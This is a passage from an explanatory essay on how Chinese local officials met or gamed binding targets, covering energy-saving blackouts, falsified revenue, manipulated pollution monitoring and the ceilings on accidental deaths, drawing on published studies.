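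The rush was also a small part of the five-year result. The last year contributed only 3.5 of the 19.1 percentage points, and some of that came from ordinary improvements. Slides published by Brookings (2012) attribute about 70% of the fall to technological progress and about a quarter to changes in economic structure. Technological improvements such as better kilns keep saving coal after the deadline. Qi Ye, a professor of environmental policy at Tsinghua University, argues in *Getting off the roller-coaster* that the plan demonstrated commitment and effective policy, though he admits that it sometimes lacked efficiency. The title refers to the way energy intensity fell, rebounded with the stimulus, and fell again.

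The blackouts show that Anping's leaders were afraid of missing the target, so it was not only for show. The way they pursued it is harder to defend, because they turned off a hospital's electricity rather than restrain the county's main industry. If the same fear had made them act two years earlier, while there was still time to replace equipment, they would have saved more energy and hurt fewer people.

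The centre seems to have drawn that lesson. In March 2011 Zhang apologised, saying that the NDRC "did not give proper guidance", according to China Daily (2011). He blamed the mistakes on inexperience with such targets and promised not to repeat them. In a notice that August (text from Xinhua), the State Council told provinces to prevent energy-saving work from being slack early on and tight at the end. The NDRC also began warning provinces during the year. In November 2011 it put Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Inner Mongolia, among others, on its highest alert level.

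According to the National Development and Reform Commission's *2011 Energy-saving target and results by province* (2012), Jiangsu recorded a cut of 3.52% against a goal of 3.5%, and Inner Mongolia 2.51% against 2.5%. Zhejiang missed its goal of 3.5%, with a cut of 3.07%. Of the 30 provinces listed, 24 met their goals, although the country clearly missed its own that year. The alerts may have prompted some well-timed effort in Jiangsu and Inner Mongolia, but they did not stop provinces from only narrowly meeting their goals.

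### Red alerts and a coal shortage in 2021

By 2021 provinces had to limit their total energy use as well as their energy intensity, a policy known as dual control. The NDRC checked both during the year and published warnings in traffic-light colours. On 17 August it gave red alerts to ten provinces that had missed one or both targets in the first half: Fujian, Guangdong, Guangxi, Hubei, Jiangsu, Ningxia, Qinghai, Shaanxi, Xinjiang and Yunnan. They had to take corrective action, and S&P Global (2021) reports that they responded by cutting power supplies, especially to energy-intensive industries.

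The 2021 cuts came in the first year of a five-year plan, when provinces still had more than four years to meet their 2025 targets, so the five-year deadline can't explain the hurry. The early warnings were supposed to prevent a last-minute rush, but they had given provinces a new deadline every few months.

The alerts came when demand for Chinese exports had recovered from the pandemic, coal was scarce and expensive, and the state was holding down the price of electricity. Generators lost money on the power they sold, and many cut production. By late September about 20 provinces had some form of rationing. The second column of the table below gives the Chinese press's explanations for each region, as collected in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 30 September 2021* (2021). The third column adds evidence from S&P Global and Bagshaw's *A desperate China is turning its lights off*.

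| Province | Main cause reported | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu | Dual control | On red alert for both targets |
| Zhejiang | Dual control | Coal was also short |
| Yunnan | Dual control | Too little rain for hydropower |
| Guangdong | Power shortage | On red alert for both targets |
| Hunan, Anhui | Power shortage | Factories had to work at off-peak hours |
| Liaoning, Jilin, Heilongjiang | Expensive and scarce coal, weak wind | Households lost power without notice |

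The north-east is the clearest case of a real shortage that was enough to cause power cuts without any energy target. Coal plants in Liaoning were running at half capacity, and wind farms that normally supplied about 10 gigawatts produced a tiny fraction of that. Two dozen workers at one factory went to hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning after the power failed and the ventilation stopped.

Elsewhere it is hard to tell whether coal shortages or energy targets caused the cuts, but when the cuts ended offers some evidence. A province short of coal has to ration power until it gets more, while one trying to meet a target can stop once the target is within reach. In October S&P Global reported that steel cuts in late September had put most regions back on track for their energy targets, and that mills in Jiangsu, Guangdong and Guangxi were restarting. That suggests the target mattered even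 in Guangdong, where the press had mainly blamed a shortage. However, the power shortage was easing slightly in some areas by then, which may also explain the restarts. Steel is also an imperfect test because the government wanted to keep 2021 output at or below the 2020 level, and S&P Global noted weak demand from property and manufacturing.

Shi Xunpeng of the University of Technology Sydney told Carbon Brief that both causes played a part, and that some local governments rationed power even when they had enough. S&P Global itself said the curbs ignited a "tinderbox" of problems that had built up over months. That seems about right for the coastal provinces, but it overstates the curbs' role in the north-east.

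Officials had improved how they cut power since 2010. In Shaoxing, a city in Zhejiang, they sorted companies into four groups. Group A companies, which had advanced technology, low emissions and large tax bills, could operate for eight days and then had to stop for two. Group D companies, such as inefficient steel, cement and chemical makers, could operate for four days and then had to stop for six. This directed most of the cuts at firms that used energy inefficiently, though counting tax payments also protected the firms that contributed most to the city's budget.

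Outside the north-east, households also fared better in 2021 than in 2010. In 2011 the NDRC issued rules for rationing power, and energy officials said they would not allow cuts to homes, according to the headlines in CEEP-BIT's *CEC Warning Power Shortage This Summer* (2011). By the winter of 2021, Shanghai had made this a firm rule. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于印发《2021年四季度及迎峰度冬上海市有序用电方案》的通知* (2021) forbids the grid company to restrict residents' power under any circumstances, and requires it to restrict firms with high energy use and high emissions first. The outright ban seems to have worked better than the general appeals of September 2010, probably because a blackout in people's homes is hard to hide.

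### What the centre changed

The NDRC had drafted changes to dual control before the worst of the crisis, and released them on 16 September 2021. A province that met a stricter intensity target would be exempt from the assessment of its total energy use. The central government would manage the energy used by key national projects, which is close to what several provinces had asked for. The scheme also encouraged renewable energy, which Xie Chunping of the London School of Economics considered its most important instruction. But it tightened approval of new projects that used more than 50,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, so S&P Global thought it initially added to the pressure.

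In October the government tried to ease the shortage by telling mines in Inner Mongolia and Shanxi to add 160 million tonnes of capacity and allowing generators to raise their prices by up to 20% instead of 10%, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Blackouts Break Power Cutoff Pledge*. State media blamed the provinces, and the Global Times urged them to apply dual control "more prudently". Zhang had similarly complained in 2011 that local governments were going too far.

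Higher prices gave power companies a reason to run their plants, but did not address cuts made to meet a target. Later changes to the targets were more relevant to those cuts. The 2023 measure left out non-fossil energy and raw materials, and carbon targets replaced energy targets in 2026.

These changes removed some bad incentives. A province no longer improves its figures by stopping a chemical plant from turning oil into plastics. If a factory gets all its power from its own solar panels, shutting it now worsens the ratio, because GDP falls while the counted energy stays the same.

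Most homes and factories, however, get their power from a grid that still burns a lot of coal. Suppose the imaginary county from earlier gets 25 of its 100 units from non-fossil sources, so only 75 count. Cutting the homes' supply by 30% saves 3 units. If the cut falls on coal and wind in the usual proportions, 2.25 of those units count and the ratio improves by 3%, as it did under the old measure. If the grid operator turns down the coal plants first, which makes sense when wind costs almost nothing to run, all 3 units count and the ratio improves by 4%. Leaving out clean energy could therefore make a blackout slightly more tempting for a county in Anping's position.

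Limits on total energy, coal or carbon are a bigger concern than intensity targets. Shutting factories does less to meet an intensity target, because the lost output also lowers GDP. In the imaginary county, closing a tenth of factory production cuts energy use by 9% but intensity by only 3.2%. Under a limit on totals, the full 9% would count if the fuel mix stayed the same. The carbon assessment that began in 2026 makes total emissions and total coal use pass-or-fail tests every year. Homes are now largely protected, so a province slightly over its coal limit in November would probably look for the savings in its factories.

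## False figures and the effect of outside measurement

Closing a factory to stay under a coal limit saves coal, but a province can also meet the limit by changing the figure it reports, which is cheaper and attracts less attention. Local officials have made their results look better in three ways, and a remedy that stops one may not stop the others.

Officials can invent figures, such as revenue that a city never earned. They can also reclassify real events, as when a district records a park as flood defences, and they have done much the same with accidental deaths. Or they can do genuine work only where someone measures the result. A city might clean up the factories just upstream of a water monitor and ignore those just downstream. The monitor's readings are then accurate, but they are a poor guide to the rest of the river. Inventing and reclassifying both conceal what happened from the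 level above, while selective effort near a monitor is a form of gaming that doesn't require false reports.

### Three cases from June 2026

*Just how far are China's local officials going falsifying performance data* (Wei 2026) describes three cases of local governments falsifying their achievements. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Party's anti-corruption body, publicised the cases on 28 June 2026.

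The largest was in Nanning, the capital of Guangxi, which inflated its revenue for 2024 by 2.83 billion yuan. The scheme used 15 plots of land that three state-owned companies had originally received for free:

1. The city assigned each plot a value, from 840,000 yuan for the cheapest to 500 million for the most expensive.
2. The companies paid "land allocation fees" to the local finance department, which recorded the money as revenue.
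3. The finance department gave the money back to the companies and called it compensation for expropriated land.

The city used one of the plots as many as 18 times. Since the money always came back, the same cash could pay the next fee. A company that started with 100 million yuan and sent it round 28 times would add 2.8 billion to the city's recorded revenue without making the city any richer. The payments were real, so an inspector who checked only the receipts would have found nothing wrong. An inspector had to match the fees coming in with the compensation going out to detect the fraud.

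In Jiuquan, a city in Gansu, officials of Xincheng district falsely labelled a real landscaping project as flood control and water pollution control. This got them 55.95 million yuan from special long-term treasury bonds, which the project would not otherwise have received. The third case, in Zhejiang, involved hidden off-balance-sheet debt.

None of these cases concerned a binding target, but they show how much work officials will put into a good record and how hard such schemes are to detect from documents alone. Pollution is easier to check because outsiders can measure air and water themselves, so most of the good evidence on how common false figures are, and on what reduces them, concerns pollution.

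### Readings just under the limit

For years China judged a city's air by counting "blue-sky days", when an index of air pollution stayed at or below 100. In 2006-2010, a city with automatic instruments could earn up to 20 points for its air in the annual environmental assessment of major cities. If p is the share of blue-sky days in the year, the formula was

points = 20 × (p − 0.30) / 0.55

with no points below 30% and the full 20 from 85% upwards. Each extra blue-sky day was therefore worth about a tenth of a point until the city reached 310 days, and nothing after that. A day at 99 counted as much as a day at 40, while a day at 101 counted for nothing. The cities calculated and reported the daily averages themselves.

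Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for signs that cities had altered the borderline days. They obtained confidential daily readings from the national monitoring centre for 2001-2010 and concentrated on PM10, the coarser particles that caused most of the bad days. No city can control its air precisely, because wind and rain change it from day to day. Days just above the limit should therefore be about as common as days just below it. The test compares the two:

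θ = ln f⁺ − ln f⁻

where f⁺ is how often readings fall just above the limit and f⁻ is how often they fall just below. Without manipulation, θ should be close to zero. If a city reported 30 days just below the limit and only 12 just above, θ would be about −0.9.

A significant break of this kind appeared in 61 of 111 cities, including Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing but not Shanghai. Chance alone would have produced five or six. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide showed no such pattern, as expected, since they rarely determined whether a day counted as blue-sky.

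A city could close factories late in the year to get more days below the blue-sky limit. But this should not leave a sharp gap exactly at the limit, because officials can't control pollution that precisely. Ghanem and Zhang still describe their results as only suggestive. They also compared pairs of similar cities in the same weather and found that suspicious readings were more likely on days with good visibility and little wind. On such days pollution doesn't blow away, but the air looks clear enough that residents are unlikely to question a good reading.

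Officials may not have needed to make up numbers. The rules required only 12 hours of valid data for a day's PM10 average, so a city could discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment.

*A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that between 4% and 16.8% of the blue-sky days reported in Beijing each year were false. By this estimate, most of the reported blue-sky days were real, even though the city showed clear signs of manipulation.

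### What automation revealed

The test at the limit would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because its figures would be wrong all year without any gap at the limit. A later reform made it possible to detect this kind of manipulation too.

A national programme brought automatic monitoring to different cities on different dates. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu found the dates in news reports for 123 cities with 654 stations, and compared reported PM10 just before and just after each date. There is no reason for actual pollution to jump on the day a city changes its equipment. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) gives the average rise in reported pollution as 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, roughly 30% of the level after automation. The estimate was positive in more than 70% of the cities and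 statistically significant in 33 of them.

That is far more than altering borderline days could explain. If a city took 5 micrograms off 30 days a year, its annual average would fall by only 0.4 micrograms. The two studies cover different years, so they don't measure quite the same behaviour, but many cities seem to have been under-reporting pollution on ordinary days too. New instruments might also read higher than old ones for technical reasons, but then nearly every city should have shown a jump, and almost 30% did not.

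Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results, which they quote as a 35% increase, and found that they held when they accounted for the weather in other ways. They also checked satellite measurements of particles in the air, which showed no jump in the full sample and a negligible one in part of it. This means the air had stayed much the same while the reported figures changed. After automation, online searches for face masks rose by 200% and those for air filters by 28%, so people in these cities had apparently been taking fewer precautions than they would have with accurate figures.

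Automation did not end under-reporting everywhere. *Local monitoring stations under report air pollution in China* describes a study that tested five cities for 2015-2017 and found evidence of under-reporting in four, especially on heavily polluted days. The researchers say the finding doesn't overturn other evidence that China's air has improved.

### Power stations and satellites

An automatic instrument is less useful as a check if the polluter operates it. From the end of 2013, more than 14,000 Chinese firms had to upload hourly readings from sensors in their chimneys. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared such readings with sulphur dioxide measurements from a NASA satellite.

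In July 2014 the limit on sulphur dioxide in the exhaust gas of existing coal plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in the more polluted and populous "key regions". Across 256 plants in four provinces, reported concentrations dropped by 13.9% after the deadline. A satellite can't separate one chimney from another, so the researchers compared the reports with satellite data only for the 35 plants that each had at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres.

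| Region | New limit | Change reported by plants | Change seen by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most places | 200 | -32.5% | -20.8% |
| Key regions | 50 | -51% | None |

(These are changes in logarithms, which exaggerate large falls. In ordinary terms, 51% is about 40%.)

Outside the key regions, the plants' reports seem broadly honest. The satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources, so its readings should change less than those from the chimneys. When Karplus and colleagues included only plants that made up at least 70% of the nearby capacity, the satellite and chimney readings fell by almost the same amount, about 27%.

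In the key regions, the plants reported a bigger improvement, but the satellite data showed none. If the plants' reports had the same relationship to the satellite data as elsewhere, the satellite readings should have fallen by about 33%. The sample is small, but the margin of error only allows for a fall of up to about 19%. Some of the reported improvement may have been real, but probably not all of it.

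Plant managers could have falsified the readings or left out bad ones. In the key regions, but not elsewhere, reported compliance improved markedly after gaps of a few weeks in the data. Plants could also have moved production to dirtier boilers that had no sensors, in which case the readings would be real but would miss those boilers' emissions. Even so, many plants reported breaking the rule. After the deadline, reported compliance in key regions fell from 100% of hours to around half.

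The incentives to report honestly were also weak. Karplus and colleagues note that penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than penalties for exceeding the emissions limit. A plant that could not afford new equipment therefore risked little by hiding its emissions. They recommend tougher penalties for false data and more time to meet strict standards, which would leave fewer plants with a limit they cannot meet.

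### Cleaning the water upstream

The clearest example of selective effort comes from rivers. He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, studied factories near a few hundred state water monitors. A monitor detects pollution only from factories upstream of it. Planners placed most of the monitors in the 1990s, before officials' careers depended on the readings, and chose those sites by the depth, width and speed of the water. Factories just upstream and just downstream of a monitor should therefore have been similar.

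Once the readings began to count towards officials' evaluations, polluting factories just upstream of a monitor released up to 57% less organic pollution than those just downstream. The upstream factories were also at least 24% less productive, meaning they got less output from the same labour and equipment. On average, they had one more wastewater treatment system and ran for about 200 fewer hours a year. They also paid more in pollution fees, although they polluted less.

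Several further comparisons strongly suggest that officials' career incentives caused the gap in productivity. The gap appeared only after 2003, when the central government linked water readings to promotion. It existed only in polluting industries, and only within a few kilometres of a monitor. It was large where the city's Party secretary was young enough for promotion, but small and statistically insignificant where the secretary was too old.

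Automatic monitors made the gap larger. At manual stations, technicians ran the tests, and local officials could pressure them. Automatic stations sent their results straight to the central government. Guojun He and colleagues conclude that officials had been altering some of the manual readings. When that became difficult, officials needed the water at the monitor to be cleaner, so they pressed harder on the factories upstream.

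Selective effort was still better than false readings, because it cleaned some of the water. The work also extended beyond the areas around the monitors, since industrial discharges of organic pollution fell by 27.6% nationally between 2000 and 2007. He and colleagues estimate that this reduction cost more than 800 billion yuan, and the burden was uneven. Factories in the same industry, a few kilometres apart, faced very different rules depending on which side of a monitor they were on. State-owned firms seem to have escaped most of the pressure, though the sample contains few of them.

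Studies disagree about how much selective effort matters in air monitoring. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* used satellite data and found that automation reduced pollution by 3.2% close to monitors compared with areas farther away. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) reports that the citywide effect was small and statistically insignificant. By contrast, *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2024) found that real-time monitors led local governments to penalise more polluters and target them better, and that total pollution fell. The effect was stronger where officials had less scope to manipulate the data.

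The two results differ less than they seem to. Axbard and Deng estimate that fine particles fell by less than 1 microgram per cubic metre, which another study could easily fail to detect. According to HKUST, the benefit also faded gradually with distance from a monitor, reaching zero at about 120 kilometres. Most air monitors are in cities, where many people live, so cleaning up around them first is reasonable, even if officials do it for the wrong reasons.

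Satellites can reduce selective effort because they cover the whole area, and planners could also add monitors or move them without warning. These methods work for air and water but would be little help in checking a county's energy intensity, which depends on firms' fuel records and on GDP.

### Hiring the monitor

A local government that can't touch the instrument may still be able to influence whoever maintains it. At first, city environmental bureaus maintained the automatic air stations. The environment ministry found that a common trick was to spray water near the sensors, which cleans the air, but only within a few metres. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low.

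In 2016 the ministry handed almost all of the roughly 1,500 national stations to six private companies. It chose the companies by tender, paid them itself and assigned each one cities scattered across several provinces, so that none would get too close to any local government. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) examines how cities responded.

After the reform, cities became more likely to buy from the companies that monitored them. The six companies also sold equipment and services, such as extra monitoring stations for industrial zones, and a city could buy these from the company that monitored it. Fisman, Wang and Ye studied pairs of cities and companies that did any business in 2015-2018. Before the reform, a pair had a 12.5% chance of signing a new contract in any quarter. Afterwards, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for pairs in which the company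 ran the city's stations than for other pairs. Cities whose Party secretaries were still young enough for promotion accounted for the increase.

Once a city signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3 to 5% less pollution, while satellite estimates for the same places did not change. The city also penalised fewer air polluters within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with those 30 to 45 kilometres away. By one estimate, nearly all of that difference came from extra penalties for the distant firms, which tended to be smaller. The inspectors seem to have shifted their attention from the big polluters near the stations to smaller ones farther away.

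Fisman and colleagues did not find a contract that promised better readings, and they think any bargain was probably unspoken. Satellite estimates follow ground readings only loosely, so the estimates might have missed a small real improvement. However, a city that was cleaning its air would be unlikely to ease off on the largest polluters nearby. A rough calculation in the paper suggests that in the more polluted cities with contracts, the arrangement cancelled out between 65% and 100% of the benefit of real-time monitoring.

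The ministry paid the companies itself so that cities would not be paying their own monitors, but it left the companies free to sell other things to those cities. The carbon assessment that began in 2026 has a similar weak point. The NDRC may send outside verifiers to check provinces' data, and if provinces can hire the same verifiers for other work, they could influence them in the same way. A ban on such contracts would help, though Fisman and colleagues suggest that it might also discourage companies from bidding for the monitoring work.

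### The campaign on governance performance

The discipline body published the June cases jointly with the working group in charge of the Party's campaign for a "correct view of political achievement" (state media also translate "political achievement" as "governance performance"). The campaign began in late February 2026 and had largely finished by 24 August, when the Party leaders responsible for it met to review the results.

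Xinhua's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026) gives the official account behind the campaign, in which officials' misguided ideas about what counts as success lead to vanity projects, hidden risks, heavy burdens on local communities and public discontent. On this view, Nanning's false revenue came from its leaders' faulty attitudes, which study and criticism could correct.

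The campaign did much less to change how superiors evaluate officials. Xi Jinping called for promotions that reward solid work and for better "differentiated assessment", which judges places by different standards according to their circumstances. The August meeting also discussed a long-term mechanism to continue the campaign's work. But Xinhua mentions no new indicators, weights or penalties. The tougher rule on false carbon data came from the separate carbon assessment in April.

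Differentiated assessment could reduce falsification if it led to more realistic targets. A poor district that can't raise the revenue its superiors expect has a stronger motive to report false revenue than a district with an achievable target. Differentiated assessment would also give officials something else to bargain over, as provinces already bargain over their energy targets.

Whether education can change behaviour depends partly on what officials stand to lose. Suppose that missing a target honestly costs an official M, in lost awards or prospects. If she falsifies the figure and nobody notices, she loses nothing. If someone does notice, she loses M and suffers an extra punishment F. With a probability p of getting caught, lying costs less on average when

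p × (M + F) < M

or, rearranged, when p is below M / (M + F). If the extra punishment is three times as bad as missing the target, lying pays whenever the chance of detection is less than one in four. If there is no extra punishment, it pays at any chance short of certainty.

A study session doesn't directly change any of these quantities, but publicising cases can, because officials elsewhere may now think that detection is more likely or the punishment worse. Naming a regional capital makes that more convincing than naming a remote county. The formula leaves out that some officials also care about honesty for its own sake, or about what colleagues think of them, and the campaign may have had some effect on these officials.

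But these effects will probably fade, because inspectors look hardest for false achievements during a campaign and officials know when it has ended. Automation changed p permanently, and reported pollution jumped immediately. No comparable change is visible yet from the 2026 campaign, although it is too recent for a fair comparison. Its most lasting benefit may be the detailed account of Nanning's method, since auditors elsewhere can now look for land fees that are returned as compensation.

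### Do higher levels want the true figures?

All of these remedies assume that someone higher up wants to know the truth, but provincial leaders may not. They judge cities by their figures, and the centre judges the province by the total of those same figures. Suppose a province reports 199.5 million tonnes of coal against a limit of 200 million, then discovers that one of its cities has hidden a million tonnes. The province will fail its carbon assessment if its leaders correct the figure and pass if they say nothing, so they have good reason not to look closely at what cities report.

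Some of the central government's own actions also look like tolerance. The national monitoring centre held the readings in which Ghanem and Zhang found the breaks, and it could have run the same test at any time during those ten years. In 2000, when growing numbers of cars made it harder for cities to meet air standards, the regulator relaxed the standards for nitrogen dioxide and ozone. More recently, the central government revised its energy and carbon measures at times that suited it.

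The evidence that the centre was not content with false figures is stronger, at least for pollution. The centre ordered provinces to pay for automatic monitoring stations, although accurate readings were likely to make China's air look worse. It publishes the stations' readings hourly. When it learned that cities were spraying water on the sensors, it took the stations away from them. It also gave Ghanem and Zhang the confidential data they used to expose the manipulation. The study of mayors and the one-child policy reached a similar conclusion about the centre's attitude to false figures.

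A lack of capacity could also explain the slow response before automation. Fisman and colleagues note that the ministry hired private companies in 2016 because it had too few qualified staff to run the stations itself. An agency that short of staff may suspect that figures are false without being able to prove it for each city.

The two views are compatible if they apply to different levels of government. Bad data harms the central government, which may close the wrong plants or be surprised by public anger over smog. It harms provinces and cities much less, and may earn them a better rating. This would explain why the most successful reforms sent readings directly to Beijing, and why cities then tried to win over the companies that maintained the instruments.

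The centre wants accurate figures but doesn't always let outsiders check them. Until 2024, anyone could search a national database of nearly all government contracts since 2015, and Fisman and colleagues used it to find out which cities were hiring their own monitors. The public can now see only the last three years of contracts.

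## Ceilings on accidental deaths

From 2004 China set every province a yearly maximum for accidental deaths, known as a death ceiling, and provincial leaders who exceeded it could expect to miss promotion. Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012. Some of that fall was probably real, but officials very likely also adjusted figures to finish just below their ceilings, even though deaths should be harder to falsify than land revenue or air readings, because there is a body and usually a family asking questions.

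### The 2004 programme

Accidents surged in the 1990s and early 2000s. *Work Safety Regulation in China* (Suttmeier, 2023), a review of Jie Gao's book on the ceilings, links the surge to market reforms, which brought new kinds of owners into industry and reorganised the ministries that had supervised it. Local leaders had little reason to intervene, because their promotion depended largely on economic growth. Wang Xianzheng, who ran the national regulator, the State Administration of Work Safety, described the ceilings as a response to a worrying run of recent severe accidents. *Death versus GDP!* (Chan and Gao, 2012) gives them the broader purpose of turning local officials away from pursuing growth above all else.

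The State Council started the programme on 9 January 2004 with a decision that called for national and local safety targets. By 2020, it said, China's safety record should match those of other middle-income countries. The State Council's Work Safety Commission, which a vice-premier usually heads, set a national goal of 2.5% fewer accidental deaths in 2004. It then worked with the regulator to give each province its ceilings. According to Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, these covered:

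- deaths in agriculture, chemicals, coal mining, construction, fireworks and railways
- deaths in a broad group that took in other industry, other mining, commerce and trade
- deaths in severe workplace accidents (three or more killed) and very severe ones (ten or more)
- all deaths on the roads and in fires, whether or not the victims were at work
- the overall total

Road deaths dominate that total. Chan and Gao report that planners at first leaned towards leaving out road crashes, because they saw no proper way to add up crashes with such different causes, but included them in the national indicators from 2005. Crashes made up around 80% of the accidents counted in 2004-2007, and coal-mine accidents only 4.3%, so a governor worried about the overall ceiling had to focus mainly on traffic.

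Provinces differ so much in wealth and industry that no single formula suited them all. Suttmeier mentions quotas for absolute numbers, for accidents relative to economic output and for severe accidents, and says that the centre and local leaders did some bargaining over all of them.

Each quarter, the provinces reported their accidental deaths to the regulator, and the *People's Daily* printed the numbers next to the ceilings. A governor and his rivals could see how close he was to his ceiling. The regulator stopped publishing the figures at the end of 2011. Because of the Party congress in autumn 2012, it did not even collect them for the third quarter of that year.

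From 2005, provinces divided their ceilings among cities. Some also adopted rules known as "No safety, no promotion", which barred local officials from promotion unless they met their own ceilings. These rules were in effect a one-vote veto. Guangdong adopted one in 2005, and other provinces followed several years later. By June 2015, 20 of the 31 provinces had such a rule.

### A break at the ceiling

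Fisman and Wang copied the provincial figures for 2005-2012 from the *People's Daily* by hand and got some of the missing ones from the regulator. They had enough data for eight categories. For each province, year and category, they divided reported deaths by the ceiling. A ratio of 1 means the province exactly reached its ceiling, and a higher ratio means it failed to meet the target.

In an AEA interview, *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman gives the example of a province with a ceiling of 1,300 deaths. Its leaders suffer no harm at 1,300, but at 1,301 they probably won't be promoted. Accidents depend partly on luck, so even a careful province should end up slightly above its ceiling about as often as slightly below it. The researchers checked this with the same kind of test that showed days were missing just above the blue-sky limit.

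For total deaths, results just above the ceiling were about one-fifteenth as common as results just below it (an estimated log difference of −2.72). The margin of error is wide, from roughly a quarter to a fiftieth, but chance alone would almost never produce such a gap.

Fisman and Wang also compared deaths up to the end of September with three-quarters of the annual ceiling. They found a clear break only in coal mining, and that break was sharper at the end of the year. The gap opens in the last three months, when officials know how many more deaths the ceiling allows.

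Provinces could have achieved some of this honestly. A governor close to the limit in October can close dangerous mines until January, much as local leaders closed factories to meet energy targets. That would reduce deaths, but accidents are too unpredictable for closures to produce a sharp cutoff exactly at the ceiling, which altered figures explain much better.

The table lists averages for the eight categories. The last column is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results spread around the average.

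| Category | Deaths per province per year | Deaths as share of ceiling | Spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 2,961 | 94% | 6 |
| Road | 2,280 | 93% | 7 |
| Other industry, mining, commerce and trade | 391 | 94% | 14 |
| Coal mining | 125 | 82% | 37 |
| Railways | 105 | 80% | 29 |
| Severe accidents | 54 | 97% | 23 |
| Fire | 43 | 94% | 45 |
| Agriculture | 13 | 72% | 40 |

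In the two largest categories, most provinces finished just under the limit. Results in the smaller categories varied much more, since one bad accident can use up a large part of the allowance.

Every category has a statistically significant break at 1, but the breaks are smallest for severe accidents and fires. Fisman and Wang think these deaths are harder to reclassify or conceal. A fire that kills eight people attracts attention, and its victims are hard to record as having died of something else. Some firms have still tried to hide such deaths. The paper cites a 2009 *New York Times* report about a mining company that pressed victims' families to keep quiet after a collapse. Small numbers may also help explain the smaller breaks. A province that averages 54 deaths a year in severe accidents adds at least three with each accident, so it can't control how close it gets to its limit as precisely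 as it can with 2,000 road deaths.

### The seven-day rule

Fisman says in the interview that he and Wang are claiming that officials find some point in the rules where they can "fudge the numbers", not that they leave deaths unreported. The best-known example, from a 2007 report in the newspaper *Southern Weekly*, is a rule that counted a person injured in a crash as a road death only if they died within seven days. Later deaths were recorded as natural.

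Suppose a province has a ceiling of 2,000 road deaths and has recorded 1,997 by 22 December. A bus crash then fatally injures eight passengers. With ordinary treatment, six would die within a week and two later.

| | Ordinary treatment | Three patients kept alive past day seven |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers who die | 8 | 8 |
| Counted as road deaths | 6 | 3 |
| Recorded as natural deaths | 2 | 5 |
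| Province's total for the year | 2,003 | 2,000 |
| Ceiling of 2,000 | Exceeded | Met |

The dates on the death certificates are correct and match the province's report, and nobody has hidden a death or invented a number. Intensive care might even save a patient who would otherwise have died. But from the eighth day, continuing that care no longer helps officials stay under the ceiling.

This kind of reclassification takes money and hospital beds, so officials would use it only as much as they had to. That may be one reason so many provinces reported totals just below the ceiling instead of far below it. They also needed to reclassify very few deaths. A province with the average of 2,961 deaths that was heading for 1% above its ceiling had to remove about 30, or one in 76 of its road deaths.

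The definition of a workplace death also left room for interpretation. In October 2007 the regulator issued a note with no legal force that told local governments to count deaths at unlicensed firms as workplace deaths, which suggests that some had not been doing so.

### What the promotion rules changed

"No safety, no promotion" rules extended the pressure on provincial leaders to the city officials below them. Fifteen provinces adopted such rules during the years Fisman and Wang studied, so the two researchers could compare each of these provinces before and after. Without a rule, a province exceeded a given ceiling 19% of the time. With one, the chance was about 10 percentage points lower, or roughly half.

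The evidence for this effect is weak. It is significant only at the 10% level, so chance would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten if the rules had no effect. Across all provinces, including those whose rules never changed in the period, the estimate shrinks to 5 points and is not significant. The result concerns how often provinces exceeded their ceilings, although the paper's abstract mentions larger declines in deaths. When Fisman and Wang used the ratio of deaths to ceiling instead, they found no significant effect.

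The rules seem to have affected only provinces that were in danger of failing. Among provinces that met their ceilings, results looked almost the same with and without a rule. City officials may have made roads and factories safer when their own jobs were at stake. They may also have become more willing to help the province adjust its figures, since both levels now needed the same result. Fisman and Wang mention a Chinese saying that villages lie to towns, towns lie to counties, and so on up to the State Council.

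Provinces that beat their own growth targets were also less likely to exceed their ceilings on accidental deaths, so growth and safety conflicted less than one might expect. Capable governments may do well at both, or governments that make one figure look better than it is may do the same with the other.

### How much of the fall was real

Each year's ceiling depended heavily on the previous year's deaths. If a province reported 10% fewer deaths, its next ceiling was typically about 6% lower, and the old ceiling had hardly any separate effect. This strong ratchet effect gives officials a reason to report a few more deaths in a good year to keep the next ceiling higher.

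Fisman and Wang found no sign that officials padded death figures in good years to get easier ceilings later. They could check only the broad industrial and commercial group, the one category with figures from before 2004. Padding should have made falls of more than 10% rarer once there were ceilings, but they were about as common in 2005-2012 as in 1993-2003. Rises in deaths did become rarer. A governor who may leave in three years has little reason to pad the figures for an easier ceiling in the fourth.

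The ratchet also makes it hard to fake a long decline. Suppose a province really has 1,000 deaths every year, and its ceiling falls by 8% a year, roughly the national pace after 2005. To keep meeting the ceiling, it would have to hide 80 deaths in the first year, 221 in the third and 442 in the seventh. By then, moving a few crash victims past the seventh day would not be nearly enough. This suggests that at least part of the 45% was real, but does not prove it, because local governments had other ways to keep deaths out of the count.

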